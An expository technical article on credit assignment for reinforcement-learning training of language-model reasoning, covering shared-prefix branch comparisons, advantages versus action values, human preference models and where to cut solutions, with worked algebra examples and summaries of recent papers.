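# Comparing Responses That Share a Prefix: Can It Assign Credit to Individual Reasoning Steps?

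## The credit assignment problem and the idea of comparing from a shared prefix

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of many actions caused a result that comes only at the end. It is an old problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries things and receives rewards. It matters for large language models because developers now use reinforcement learning to train them to reason. The model writes out a solution to a mathematics or programming problem, and a program called a verifier checks the final answer or runs the code. The training algorithm then makes text like the successful solutions more likely and text like the failed ones less likely.

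The verifier returns one number for the whole solution. According to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), solutions run to about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for school-level problems and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. *Localizing Credit at the Divergence* (Li, Hong and Lan, 2026) describes a typical failure in which the setup is correct, one line of algebra is wrong, and the final answer follows from that mistake. A reward of zero marks the solution as wrong but doesn't identify which line caused the failure.

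One remedy is to return to a point partway through a response, keep everything before it, and have the model continue from there several times. Because the continuations share a prefix, any difference in their outcomes must come from what the model wrote after that point, apart from sampling luck. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) calls the return to an earlier point a reset. It treats the new continuations as a counterfactual group, which shows what would have happened if the model had continued differently. The shared prefix holds no information about which continuation is better, so the training method in *R$^3$L* (2026) leaves it out of the update.

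*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) restarted failed solutions from the last valid segment before they went wrong. In a substantial share of cases, at least one new continuation reached the right answer. One success among several tries is a low bar, but it suggests that many failed solutions could still have been completed correctly from partway through.

### Writing as a sequence of decisions

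Reinforcement learning describes behaviour in terms of states and actions. For a language model, the state is the prefix, which is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The action is what the model writes next. Researchers disagree about how big an action should be. It can be a single token, a line, or what Samanta and colleagues call a thought, a stretch of reasoning whose end the model marks itself. They consider single tokens too fine a unit when the only reward comes at the end. Below, a "step" is any unit that researchers treat as one action.

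Here $s$ is a prefix, $a$ is a step, and the reward is 1 if the verifier accepts the solution and 0 otherwise.

- The success value $V(s)$ is the probability that the model, continuing from $s$ in its usual way, reaches a rewarded answer.
- The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the same probability once the model has written step $a$ after $s$.
- The advantage is the difference, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. It measures how much the step helps compared with what the model would do on average from that prefix.

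$V(s)$ is the average of $Q(s,a)$ over the steps the model might take, weighted by how often it takes them, so the advantages at any one prefix average to zero. These quantities are simpler for text than for, say, robotics, because nothing random happens between steps and the new prefix is just the old one with the step appended. Yao, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back to the Definition* that $Q(s,a)$ therefore equals $V$ of the next prefix when there is no reward along the way and no discount for delay. A step's advantage is then the change in $V$ when the model writes that step.

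We can't observe $V$ directly, so we usually estimate it by sampling rollouts, which are complete responses or completions from a given prefix, and counting how many succeed. With 64 rollouts and a true value near one half, the standard error is about 0.06. A trainer that starts with 8 solutions of 20 steps each and samples 7 extra continuations at every intermediate prefix needs roughly a thousand extra completions for one problem. Yao and colleagues judge this kind of sampling essentially infeasible for long tasks.

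### A worked example

In an invented example, the model solves an algebra problem half the time. Its first two steps set up the equation sensibly. At step 3 it expands the bracket in $12 - (x - 5)$, correctly writing $12 - x + 5$ two-thirds of the time and making a sign error, $12 - x - 5$, the other third.

| Step the model writes | V before the step | Q of the step | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
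| Step 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | +0.05 |
| Step 2 | 0.55 | 0.60 | +0.05 |
| Step 3, sign error (one time in three) | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.50 |
| Step 3, correct line (two times in three) | 0.60 | 0.85 | +0.25 |

The values of the two versions of step 3, weighted by their probabilities, average to the value before the step: $\tfrac{1}{3}(0.10) + \tfrac{2}{3}(0.85) = 0.60$. The sign error still leaves a 10% chance of success because the model sometimes corrects it. The correct line leaves a 15% chance of failure because the model can still make a mistake in the remaining algebra.

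The advantages along a solution sum to the final reward minus $V$ at the prompt, since each step starts from the value at which the last one ended. A rollout that makes the sign error and fails has advantages of +0.05, +0.05 and −0.50, and its remaining steps add −0.10. The total is −0.50, which is the final reward of 0 minus the starting value of 0.50. An outcome reward gives a trainer that total, and credit assignment means recovering the advantage of each step from it.

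### What the common training methods do with the reward

Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the finished response. Process supervision gives feedback on each intermediate step, usually through a process reward model (PRM), a model or rule that scores each step. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges*, note that PRMs usually depend on costly step-by-step labels, and that on hard problems even experts find it unclear whether an intermediate step is correct. PRM scores can also measure different things. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), the score is the probability that the solution so far contains a mistake. The trained critic in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) estimates $V$ instead, so a sound but unpromising line of reasoning would look fine on the first measure and bad on the second.

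Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is the standard algorithm for training on verifiable rewards. Its predecessor PPO trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate $V$ at each token. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and scores each one against the rest:

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

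Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and the mean and standard deviation are computed over the group. The token position $t$ does not appear on the right-hand side, so every token in a rollout gets the same advantage.

In the worked example, if the trainer samples eight rollouts and four succeed, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each token of a successful rollout gets +1 and each token of a failed one gets −1. In a failed rollout with the sign error, steps 1 and 2 get −1, the same as the error, even though each raised the chance of success by 0.05. Occasionally the model makes the sign error and catches it later in a successful rollout, and then the error gets +1. Averaging over many rollouts that pass through the same steps would correct this. Rollouts that overlap do give GRPO something like a step-level reward on their common tokens, but long solutions seldom share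 more than a short stretch. If all eight rollouts succeed or all eight fail, the rewards don't vary and the group provides no training signal.

Yao and colleagues show that GRPO's calculation, apart from the division by the standard deviation, matches the textbook definition of advantage if the whole response counts as a single action. The prompt is then the state, the group mean estimates $V$ at the prompt, and the reward of a rollout is its $Q$. The mismatch arises when GRPO assigns that same number to every token. Plain GRPO therefore already compares continuations of a shared prefix, the prompt, and a natural next step is to move the prefix further into the response. *DeepSeekMath* also took the other route, using a PRM. It normalizes the step scores across the group and gives each token the sum of the normalized scores from the steps that end at or after it.

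Another family of methods learns from pairs. A judge looks at two responses and says which is better. The Bradley-Terry model turns such judgements into rewards by assuming that response $y_1$ beats $y_2$ with probability

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference in reward counts. Add ten points to both responses and the prediction stays the same. Preferences of this kind can therefore rank two continuations without showing whether either is any good.

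Direct preference optimization (DPO), from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains the model on such pairs without building a separate reward model first. It treats the model's own probabilities as an implicit reward, $h(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$, where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the method holds the two together. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$ the loss is

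$$-\log \sigma\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big)$$

Reducing the loss raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, most strongly when the implicit reward is currently higher for the rejected response.

If the two responses open with the same tokens, those tokens add the same amount to both terms and cancel, so DPO ignores a shared prefix without masking. Its treatment of the tokens after the split is more doubtful. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), which describes a Microsoft language model, argues that once two texts have diverged substantially, comparing their token probabilities is "not very meaningful", and that the signal should come from the first tokens after they diverge. The report offers this as an intuition, and it is a reasonable one, because the later tokens are conditioned on different prefixes and are no longer alternatives to each other.

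### Divergence point, first error and pivotal step

The place where a good solution and a bad one diverge is different from the place where the bad one went wrong, but it is easy to confuse the two. People also confuse both with a third place.

The divergence point of two responses to the same prompt is the first position at which they differ. Li and colleagues define it as the smallest $t$ at which token $t$ differs between the two rollouts. A program can find it by comparing the strings, without interpreting them.

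The first error is the earliest step in a solution that is logically wrong. It is a property of a single solution, and finding it takes a judge who understands the subject. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* counts a step as an error if its result is factually false or does not validly follow from the steps it rests on. One such step invalidates the whole chain if the solution never revisits earlier steps, but current models do revisit them and may correct the error. *InT* (2026) therefore instructs the model that checks for mistakes to skip any that the solution later corrects or disputes, and to report the first "critical" error that remains. The two rules can identify different steps in the same solution.

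The pivotal step is one that sharply raises or lowers $V$, whether or not the step is wrong. It depends on both the text and the model, and finding it requires rollouts. The idea comes from the *Phi-4 Technical Report*, which gives the example of a model clearing fractions from an equation. Multiplying both sides by each denominator separately and cross-multiplying are equally valid, but the model succeeded more reliably when it cross-multiplied.

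In a small invented example, the divergence point, the pivotal step and the first error all fall in different places. The problem is to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 40 that are not multiples of 4. One rollout begins "We want the sum", takes the full total of 820, subtracts 220 for the multiples of 4, and correctly gets 600. The other begins "We need the sum", starts adding the thirty numbers one at a time, and a few additions in writes $24 + 9 = 32$. The divergence point is the second word, "want" against "need", and it changes nothing. The pivotal step is the choice to add one at a time. That plan is valid, but suppose this model nearly always makes a mistake somewhere in a long sum, so that $V$ falls from 0.80 to 0.12. The first error is the bad addition, which takes $V$ from 0.12 to 0.03. A trainer who penalized only the arithmetic error would leave the bad plan in place, even though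 the plan caused most of the drop in $V$.

Real solutions behave like this too. In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran 64 rollouts at each token position they evaluated, for seven small models, and looked for tokens where the estimated success probability dropped by more than sampling noise could explain. One solution to a problem from the American competition AIME 2025 had two such drops, from 0.69 to 0.34 and from 0.44 to 0.16. Neither was at the arithmetic mistake, a miscomputed 443. The model then wrote "But wait" and began to correct its work, the probability rose to 0.80, and the final answer was right. Of the 358 solutions with at least one such drop, 32.4% still reached the correct answer.

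*Critical Tokens Matter* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found similar evidence. It took 100 wrong solutions from each of two sets of mathematics problems and looked in each solution for the first token after which none of 64 rollouts succeeded and success stayed below 5% from then on. That token differed from the one human annotators had marked as the error in 65% of cases for the easier set (GSM8K) and 87% for the harder one (MATH). On the harder problems, it came before the marked error 56 times and after it 31 times. These percentages probably overstate the gap that matters for training, because even a one-token difference counts as a mismatch and because the criterion finds where success becomes very unlikely, which can be well after the biggest drop. But the choice of criterion can't easily explain the cases where the token came before the error, since the model was already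 likely to fail while its text was still correct.

The estimated value $V$ sometimes drops right where the reasoning goes wrong. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* shows two failed solutions in which this happens well before the final answer. In one, $V$ falls at a wrong counting formula, and in the other, at an expression set equal to 1/2 that should have been 0. These examples are hand-picked and their values come from a trained critic, so they show that a drop can mark an error but give little evidence of how often it does.

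The literature adds to the confusion by using "divergence point" in different ways. Xie, You and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, pair a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem and call the first substantive mistake the divergence point. Chen and colleagues use the term for the point where the model's internal activations in the two solutions begin to follow different distributions. By their definition, two texts can differ in wording for a long stretch without diverging. A result about the divergence point in one paper may therefore not hold under the other's definition.

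The three also differ in how hard they are to find. A simple string comparison finds the divergence point, while finding the first error requires a judge, who is expensive and fallible, and finding the pivotal step takes dozens of rollouts per position. Methods that compare from a shared prefix use the divergence point as a proxy for one of the other two. In the algebra example, this works if the trainer cuts the solution after step 2 and compares a continuation that makes the sign error with one that does not. The texts then diverge at step 3, which is also the first error and the pivotal step. If the trainer instead compares two whole solutions from the prompt, they may diverge at an opening word. The question is when the divergence point coincides with the first error or the pivotal step.

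## What a comparison at a divergence point measures

Suppose a trainer cuts the algebra solution after step 2 and compares the two ways of writing step 3. The correct expansion leads to a right answer 85% of the time, and the sign error 10% of the time. Call the shared prefix $s$ and the two steps $a$ and $b$. Then

$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,b) = \big[Q(s,a) - V(s)\big] - \big[Q(s,b) - V(s)\big] = A(s,a) - A(s,b)$$

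Both steps start from the same prefix, so its value cancels when one advantage is subtracted from the other. In the example, the action values differ by 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75, and the advantages differ by 0.25 − (−0.50) = 0.75. Ranking the two steps doesn't require an estimate of how hard the problem is or how well the first two steps went, so the comparison doesn't need the second network that PPO needs.

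The ranking holds only for the model that writes the continuations. A model with better arithmetic might do equally well with both ways of clearing fractions in the *Phi-4 Technical Report*'s example. If a stronger model finishes both branches, the trainer learns which step is better for that model, but the model being trained may do better with the other one.

### What the cancellation leaves open

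A step can win a comparison even when both steps are bad. If the model can make the sign error in two ways, with action values of 0.10 and 0.05, the first wins by 0.05 even though it lowers the chance of success by 0.50. To find the advantage, the trainer needs either a fair sample of the steps the model would take from $s$ or a separate estimate of $V(s)$. *GPO* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimates $V(s)$ separately. It samples several continuations from each of two consecutive prefixes and takes the difference in average reward as the advantage of the step between them.

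Steps at different prefixes are harder to compare, because the two prefix values no longer cancel:

$$Q(s,a) - Q(s',b) = A(s,a) - A(s',b) + V(s) - V(s')$$

Suppose one rollout makes the sign error, which leaves it with a 10% chance of success, then corrects it at step 4, raising the chance to 45%. Another rollout expands the bracket correctly and has a routine line at step 4 that leaves its chance at 85%. The correction has an advantage of +0.35 and the routine line an advantage of zero. But if the trainer compares the two steps by how often they lead to success, the routine line scores higher, 0.85 to 0.45. Yao and colleagues find this bias in methods that score each step against the same-numbered steps in other rollouts. By step 4 those rollouts usually have different prefixes, and the bias grows as the rollouts become more varied.

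The comparison also doesn't test whether a step is logically correct. Suppose the model can either prove a formula or guess it from three small cases. If the guess leads to an accepted answer 70% of the time and the proof only 40%, the guess has the higher action value. Sampling more continuations doesn't correct this when the verifier checks only the final answer.

### What one pair of continuations shows

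In practice nobody knows the success rates in advance, and a trainer may have only one full continuation from each branch. If the two outcomes are independent, the algebra example gives these probabilities:

| | Sign-error branch succeeds | Sign-error branch fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct branch succeeds** | 0.085 (tie) | 0.765 |
| **Correct branch fails** | 0.015 | 0.135 (tie) |

The correct branch alone succeeds with probability 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.765, and the wrong branch alone with probability 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015. The other 22% of pairs tie. Ties contribute zero, so the average difference in reward is 0.765 − 0.015 = 0.75, which equals the difference in advantage. A single pair therefore gives an unbiased but noisy measurement of that difference.

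The noise does little harm here because the gap in action values is so large that the correct line wins 98% of the pairs that have a winner. Most gaps are smaller. For two steps with action values of 0.60 and 0.50, half the pairs tie, and the better step wins only 60% of the rest.

A correct ranking still leaves the question of which part of the winning continuation deserves the credit. Advantages add up along a continuation just as they do along a whole solution. So if $L_a$ is the sum of the advantages of all the steps after $a$, and $L_b$ the same for $b$, the difference in reward is

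$$r_a - r_b = \big[A(s,a) - A(s,b)\big] + \big[L_a - L_b\big]$$

Usually the correct branch succeeds and the wrong one fails, so the difference, correct minus wrong, is 1. Step 3 contributes 0.75 of that and the later steps contribute 0.25. Rarely, the branch with the sign error recovers and succeeds, while the branch that expands the bracket correctly makes a later mistake and fails. The difference is then −1. Step 3 still contributes +0.75, but the later steps contribute −1.75. If the trainer makes every token of the winning suffix more likely and every token of the losing one less likely, the model learns to make the sign error.

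Averaging over continuations fixes this. Because advantages average to zero at every prefix, $L_a$ and $L_b$ average to zero over the continuations the model might write. If the trainer samples many continuations after each version of step 3, the effects of later steps average out, leaving only the difference between the two versions.

Sampling many continuations also handles trivial divergence points. If two solutions diverge where one uses "want" and the other "need", a comparison of that single pair can still have a winner, and the trainer would then credit everything after that word. With many continuations from each word, the two success rates are nearly equal, which shows that the choice didn't matter.

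The trainer's choice of which continuations to pair also matters. If the trainer samples two continuations from the prefix after step 2, their outcomes differ 48% of the time. In 28% of those cases, both continuations contain the same version of step 3, so something after step 3 must have caused the difference.

Smaller gaps need more continuations to detect. With eight per branch, the standard error of the difference in the algebra example is about 0.16, which is small enough to detect a gap of 0.75. For the steps with values of 0.60 and 0.50, even 64 continuations per branch leave a standard error of about 0.09, nearly as large as the gap. Reducing it to half the gap takes almost 200 per branch.

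Yao and colleagues prove that scoring a step by the average value of the prefix it leads to never gives a larger squared error than scoring it by the outcome of the single continuation that happened to follow. The error is strictly smaller whenever some steps can lead to both success and failure. The proof assumes that the trainer knows the values exactly, in which case the averaged score equals the advantage and has no error, so it doesn't show how well averaging works with a few noisy samples. It does show how much error comes from using a single continuation. In the algebra example, the typical error in scoring step 3 is about 0.34, which is larger than the correct line's whole advantage of 0.25.

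### Which steps appear in successful continuations

A trainer can also keep only the successful continuations and count how often each next step appears among them. Let $\pi(y \mid h)$ be the probability that the model writes token $y$ after prefix $h$, and $\pi^{+}(y \mid h)$ the probability of the same token among continuations that succeed. Bayes' rule gives

$$\pi^{+}(y \mid h) = \pi(y \mid h)\,\frac{V(hy)}{V(h)}$$

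where $hy$ is the prefix with $y$ added. Li and colleagues treat this as the ideal next-token distribution for a teacher. It is the model's own distribution, with each token made more or less likely according to how much it changes the chance of success. The same formula works for whole steps. In the algebra example the correct line goes from a probability of 0.667 to 0.667 × 0.85/0.60 = 0.944, and the sign error falls from 0.333 to 0.056.

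Since $V(hy)$ is $V(h)$ plus the advantage of $y$, the ratio $V(hy)/V(h)$ equals $1 + A(h,y)/V(h)$. Conditioning on success therefore makes a token more likely exactly when its advantage is positive, and the same positive advantage produces a larger relative increase when success from the prefix is rare. For example, a token that raises the chance of success from 0.05 to 0.10 doubles in probability, while a token that raises it from 0.80 to 0.85 becomes only about 6% more likely, though both have an advantage of 0.05.

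A model that followed $\pi^{+}$ at every token would always succeed, because tokens that can't lead to success have probability zero. Nobody can compute $\pi^{+}$ directly, since that would require $V$ after every possible token, but a trainer can sample from it by keeping only the successful rollouts. Li and colleagues use such samples for hindsight self-distillation, in which the model rescores a failed rollout with a successful one in its context.

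One sample is weak evidence about any particular token, though. In the algebra example, about one in 18 successful continuations contains the sign error. Li and colleagues prove only that the token in a successful rollout has nonzero probability under $\pi^{+}$, not that it is the best choice.

### Why advantages work as step rewards and action values can fail

Reinforcement learning adds up the rewards for all the steps in a solution and makes solutions with a high total more likely. A trainer who wants to reward each step therefore needs scores that still make sense when added up across different prefixes. Advantages have this property. The reason is the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002. Let $\mu$ be the policy whose continuations supplied the values, $\pi$ the policy in training, and $J$ a policy's overall success rate. Then

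$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t A^{\mu}(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

where the average runs over solutions that $\pi$ writes. For text the proof is short. The advantages under $\mu$ still add up to the final reward minus $\mu$'s value at the prompt when another policy wrote the solution. Averaged over the solutions that $\pi$ writes, the final reward is $J(\pi)$, and $\mu$'s value at the prompt is $J(\mu)$.

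The success rate of $\mu$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, so maximizing the total advantage is the same as maximizing $\pi$'s success rate, whether $\mu$ is an old checkpoint, a different model or a poor solver. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) uses the lemma to prove that any policy's advantage function is a valid step reward.

They also bound how much estimation error can hurt the trained policy. If the estimated advantages have a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$, and the training algorithm finds the best policy for those estimates, that policy falls short of the true optimum by at most $2H\sqrt{C\varepsilon}$. Here $H$ is the number of steps, and $C$ measures how much more often some policy could reach a given prefix and step than the data did. For text, $C$ can be enormous, because each prefix contains the whole history and a new policy soon writes prefixes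 that the data doesn't contain. The bound therefore guarantees an optimal policy when the advantages are exact, but it guarantees little when they are rough estimates on long solutions.

Jia and colleagues use a two-step task to show that action values, which measure how likely a solution is to succeed after each step, can fail as an alternative. The solver first goes left or right, and neither move earns anything. It then chooses a good or a bad finish. After left, the good finish earns 1 and the bad one earns 0. After right, they earn 2/3 and 1/2. The policy $\mu$ that supplies the values goes left and always chooses the bad finish.

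| Path | True reward | Sum of action values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, good finish | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Left, bad finish | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Right, good finish | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| Right, bad finish | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

A policy trained to maximize the sum of action values goes right and earns 2/3, a third less than the maximum, because that sum includes the same expected reward twice. Going right is credited with 1/2 for what it makes possible, and the finish is then credited with that 1/2 again. The sums of advantages match the true rewards exactly, because $\mu$ earns zero.

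The double counting also rewards padding in a long solution. Once the model has an 85% chance of success, each line that merely restates the previous one has an action value of 0.85 and an advantage of zero. If action values were used as rewards, the model could increase its total reward by adding such lines.

Jia and colleagues call the use of action values in place of a reward model "theoretically incorrect". The counterexample supports that, but it relies on a policy that always picks the worse finish, and it doesn't show how often the problem arises in real training. The problem arises when a trainer adds scores from different prefixes without first subtracting the value of each prefix. It doesn't affect comparisons at a single prefix, because action values and advantages there differ by the same constant for every step.

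The same task shows a limit of comparing at one prefix. At the first choice, right is worth 1/2 and left 0 under $\mu$, even though left leads to the best result. A policy that takes the step with the higher advantage at each prefix goes right and chooses the good finish. It earns 2/3, which is better than $\mu$'s zero but not the best. If the trainer estimates the values again using the improved policy, left is worth 1 and right 2/3, so the ranking flips. A trainer who uses branch comparisons this way has to repeat them as the model changes, because a step can look bad only because the current model continues badly from it.

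### What a human preference between continuations means

So far a verifier has decided which continuations succeed. When a person compares two continuations, it is less clear what the preference measures, especially if they are unfinished. The usual assumption is that people prefer the segment with the higher partial return, meaning the reward collected within it. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) propose that people instead prefer the segment with lower regret, meaning that its steps come closer to the best available ones.

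Both models turn scores into preferences as the Bradley-Terry model does. For partial return, the score of a segment is the sum of its rewards. For regret, it is

$$-\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[Q^*(s_t,a_t) - V^*(s_t)\big] = \sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t)$$

where $\sigma$ is the segment and the star marks values under an optimal policy. No step can beat the optimal policy, so $A^*$ is never above zero.

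Their example compares two short clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car is speeding towards the wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it escapes a crash with a scrape. The scrape carries a penalty, so the car about to crash ranks higher by partial return, while the one that escaped ranks higher by regret. In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) make the same point about tasks with a reward only at the goal. Two segments that both stop short of the goal have the same partial return, even if one moved towards it and the other away.

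In an unfinished mathematical solution, for example, neither the correct expansion nor the sign error has received any reward yet, so their partial returns are equal, and a judge who prefers the correct line must be using something other than partial return. The distinction disappears if both continuations run to the end. Knox and colleagues show that the two models agree when the segments have the same starting point, nothing random happens between steps, and both reach an end state. The value of the starting point then cancels, as it does for $Q$ and $A$, and only the final rewards remain.

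Regret doesn't fit text perfectly either. An optimal solver could notice the sign error on the next line and correct it, so with no penalty for length, $V^*$ would stay at 1 and the error would have zero regret. A person who marks it down must be thinking of a less capable solver or judging the logic directly. Regret also doesn't penalize a model for guessing the right answer, because an optimal solver would have written the same answer. This differs from Knox and colleagues' example of buying a lottery ticket that happens to win, where partial return can reward the purchase but regret penalizes the bad decision. The lottery's outcome depends on a draw the buyer can't predict, while the success of a model's guess depends only on the words it chooses. The example applies more directly when a model uses tools or talks to people, whose responses it can't predict.

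The two interpretations lead to different training. If preferences reflect partial return, the trainer learns a reward function from them and still has to work out which earlier steps made the later rewards possible. If they reflect regret, the learned function is an advantage that already accounts for later rewards, and the model can take the step with the highest score.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, asked what happens when a trainer mistakenly uses a learned advantage as a reward. If it is the exact optimal advantage, the same policies remain optimal, and learning gets easier because each step's reward already contains the information needed to act well. This agrees with the result of Jia and colleagues when $\mu$ is the optimal policy. With that choice of $\mu$, taking the best-scoring step at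 each prefix is also enough to act optimally.

A learned advantage is less safe because preferences between segments of equal length can't reveal a constant offset in the score of every step, and such an offset changes how solutions with different numbers of steps compare. In small grid worlds, Knox and colleagues found that such errors can make a policy avoid finishing or finish too early, depending on whether it could collect a positive total by going round in a loop. Of 1,080 runs, 75 showed a difference in performance between using the learned function as a reward and following it directly, and 73 of those differences were in the direction they had predicted. A model writing text can't return to an earlier prefix, but it can always add lines that change nothing, so a positive offset could similarly encourage padding.

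When preferences are collected only at shared prefixes, the offset can differ from one prefix to the next, so a reward model fitted to them might learn advantages, action values or something in between. All of these would predict the judges' choices equally well, but action values can favour the wrong solution when the trainer adds them up. Knox and colleagues tested a correction that shifts the scores so that the best step in each state gets zero. In 90 small grid worlds, this removed the difference between the two uses of the learned function. They don't recommend it in practice, because it could change which policy is best if the preferences actually reflected partial return.

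Hejna and colleagues avoid the offset by not learning a separate score. They use a version of reinforcement learning that also rewards a policy for keeping its choices varied. In that setting the optimal advantage is proportional to the log-probability of the step under the optimal policy, $A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$, where $\alpha$ sets how much variety counts. Leaving out the discount for delay, the probability that a judge prefers segment $\sigma^+$ to $\sigma^-$ becomes

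$$\sigma\Big(\alpha \sum_{\sigma^+} \log \pi^*(a_t \mid s_t) - \alpha \sum_{\sigma^-} \log \pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)\Big)$$

where the $\sigma$ outside the brackets is the logistic function. The trainer can fit the model to the preferences directly, much as DPO does with whole responses. The probabilities at each prefix have to add up to one, which leaves no room for an arbitrary offset.

On simulated robot tasks, the method matched earlier approaches based on reinforcement learning while running 1.6 times as fast with a quarter of the parameters. With denser preference data, it beat them on five of six tasks. These results are weak evidence of how well it would work on mathematical reasoning. Even with this method, one preference constrains only the sum over a segment, so a trainer who wants to credit one step has to use shorter segments or collect many comparisons in which that step varies.

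Some evidence suggests that people's preferences are closer to regret. Knox and colleagues (2022) had Mechanical Turk workers compare short segments of a delivery vehicle moving around a grid, with a large reward for reaching the destination and a large penalty for hitting a sheep. The regret model predicted their choices better, and the rewards learned with it led to better policies. But the grid was simple enough for people to recognize a good move. The regret model assumes that judges can do this, and Knox and colleagues note that the assumption is weaker when the judge has less expertise. On a hard proof, a judge may not know which of two lines is more promising.

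How researchers present the task also affects people's choices. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to steer people towards a chosen preference model in similar grid tasks. Showing people each segment's partial return or regret, or training them to apply the model, brought their choices close to it. Changing only the wording of the question had a weaker effect, significant for some models in some settings. In a follow-up, people trained in one task and then moved to another no longer followed one of the models at all, perhaps because the procedure was too tiring.

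Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also consider a third model, in which people judge how much a segment changes the expected final result. This equals regret when nothing random happens between steps, as when a language model writes a solution on its own. They add that most training of language models on human preferences treats a whole response as a single step, which hides the differences between all three models. Those differences can matter when people compare unfinished solutions, so a trainer has to decide what the comparison means. Asking which continuation has got further can produce a different winner from asking which one reasons better.

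## Choosing where to branch

A trainer comparing continuations must decide where to cut the solution. Suppose the algebra solution has ten steps and fails because of the sign error at step 3. If the trainer cuts it after step 2, the model succeeds 60% of the time, and the new continuations will include both correct and incorrect versions of step 3. The difference in action value between the two versions then accounts for about half of the variance in outcomes (0.125 of 0.24). If the trainer cuts after step 3, the sign error is already in the prefix. The model then succeeds only 10% of the time, and the continuations can differ only in whether they repair the mistake.

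The simplest rule is to cut at a random step. This needs no judge or extra computation, and it samples prefixes that the model reaches on its own. But a random cut often comes too late. If a solution has $n$ steps and the first error is at step $k$, the prefix excludes the error with probability $k/n$. For the algebra solution that is 30%, and only one cut in ten falls right before the sign error. To do better, a trainer can look for places where the model was uncertain, use rollouts to search for the largest change in $V$, or use a judge or the model itself to identify the first error.

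### Cutting where the model was unsure

A model computes a probability for every token it writes, so a trainer can find the uncertain places without extra rollouts. One measure is confidence, the probability of the token that the model wrote. Another is entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. The two measures can disagree when the model writes an unlikely token. For example, if the model gives one token a 95% probability but writes a different one, the entropy is low, but the confidence is at most 5%.

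Uncertainty matters because a token can't change the chance of success much if the model was almost certain to write it. Let $\pi$ be the probability of token $a$, and let $\bar{Q}$ be the average action value of the alternatives. $V(s)$ is the weighted average of the two, so

$$V(s) - Q(s,a) = (1-\pi)\,\big[\bar{Q} - Q(s,a)\big]$$

The bracket lies between −1 and 1, so the token can change the chance of success by at most $1-\pi$. A token with a probability of 0.99 can change it by at most 0.01, and a token that changes it by 0.2 must have had a probability of 0.8 or less. The model's confidence in a pivotal token is therefore always limited, but it can be just as unsure between "want" and "need", where the choice may not affect the answer.

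The *Phi-4 Technical Report* gives a real example, a solution by OpenAI's GPT-4o to a competition problem, with the success probability after each token estimated from 529 completions. The word "negative", with probability 0.31, and the token "(a", with probability 0.12, each changed the chance of success by at least 0.2. Many other tokens were much less likely than "negative" but made little difference.

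*Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Non-Human-Like Reasoning Path Preference Optimization* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cuts each solution just before its lowest-confidence token. A reward model scores the eight most likely tokens at that point, and the model continues from the best and the worst of them. Each continuation stops when confidence falls below a threshold or the text ends. The two segments form a preference pair for a DPO-like loss.

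The method cuts each response at the point where the model is least confident because, in a small pilot study, the first wrong step came after that point in about 75% of cases. This shows that the prefix is usually free of errors, but cutting at the first token would achieve that every time. The study doesn't show that the uncertain token led to the error.

The training results are better evidence. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the method raised one 7-billion-parameter model from 77.1% to 81.1%, while Step-DPO, which cuts at the first wrong step, left it at 76.7%. For a 32-billion-parameter model the gap was much smaller, 90.6% against 90.3%. Across all the models, the method raised accuracy by an average of 2.1 points on GSM8K and 1.2 on the harder MATH problems. Part of the advantage over Step-DPO may come from differences other than where the cut is made. Lu and colleagues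 trained each model on its own continuations, whereas the Step-DPO data came from stronger models or human annotators. They also used a reward model to choose which tokens to compare.

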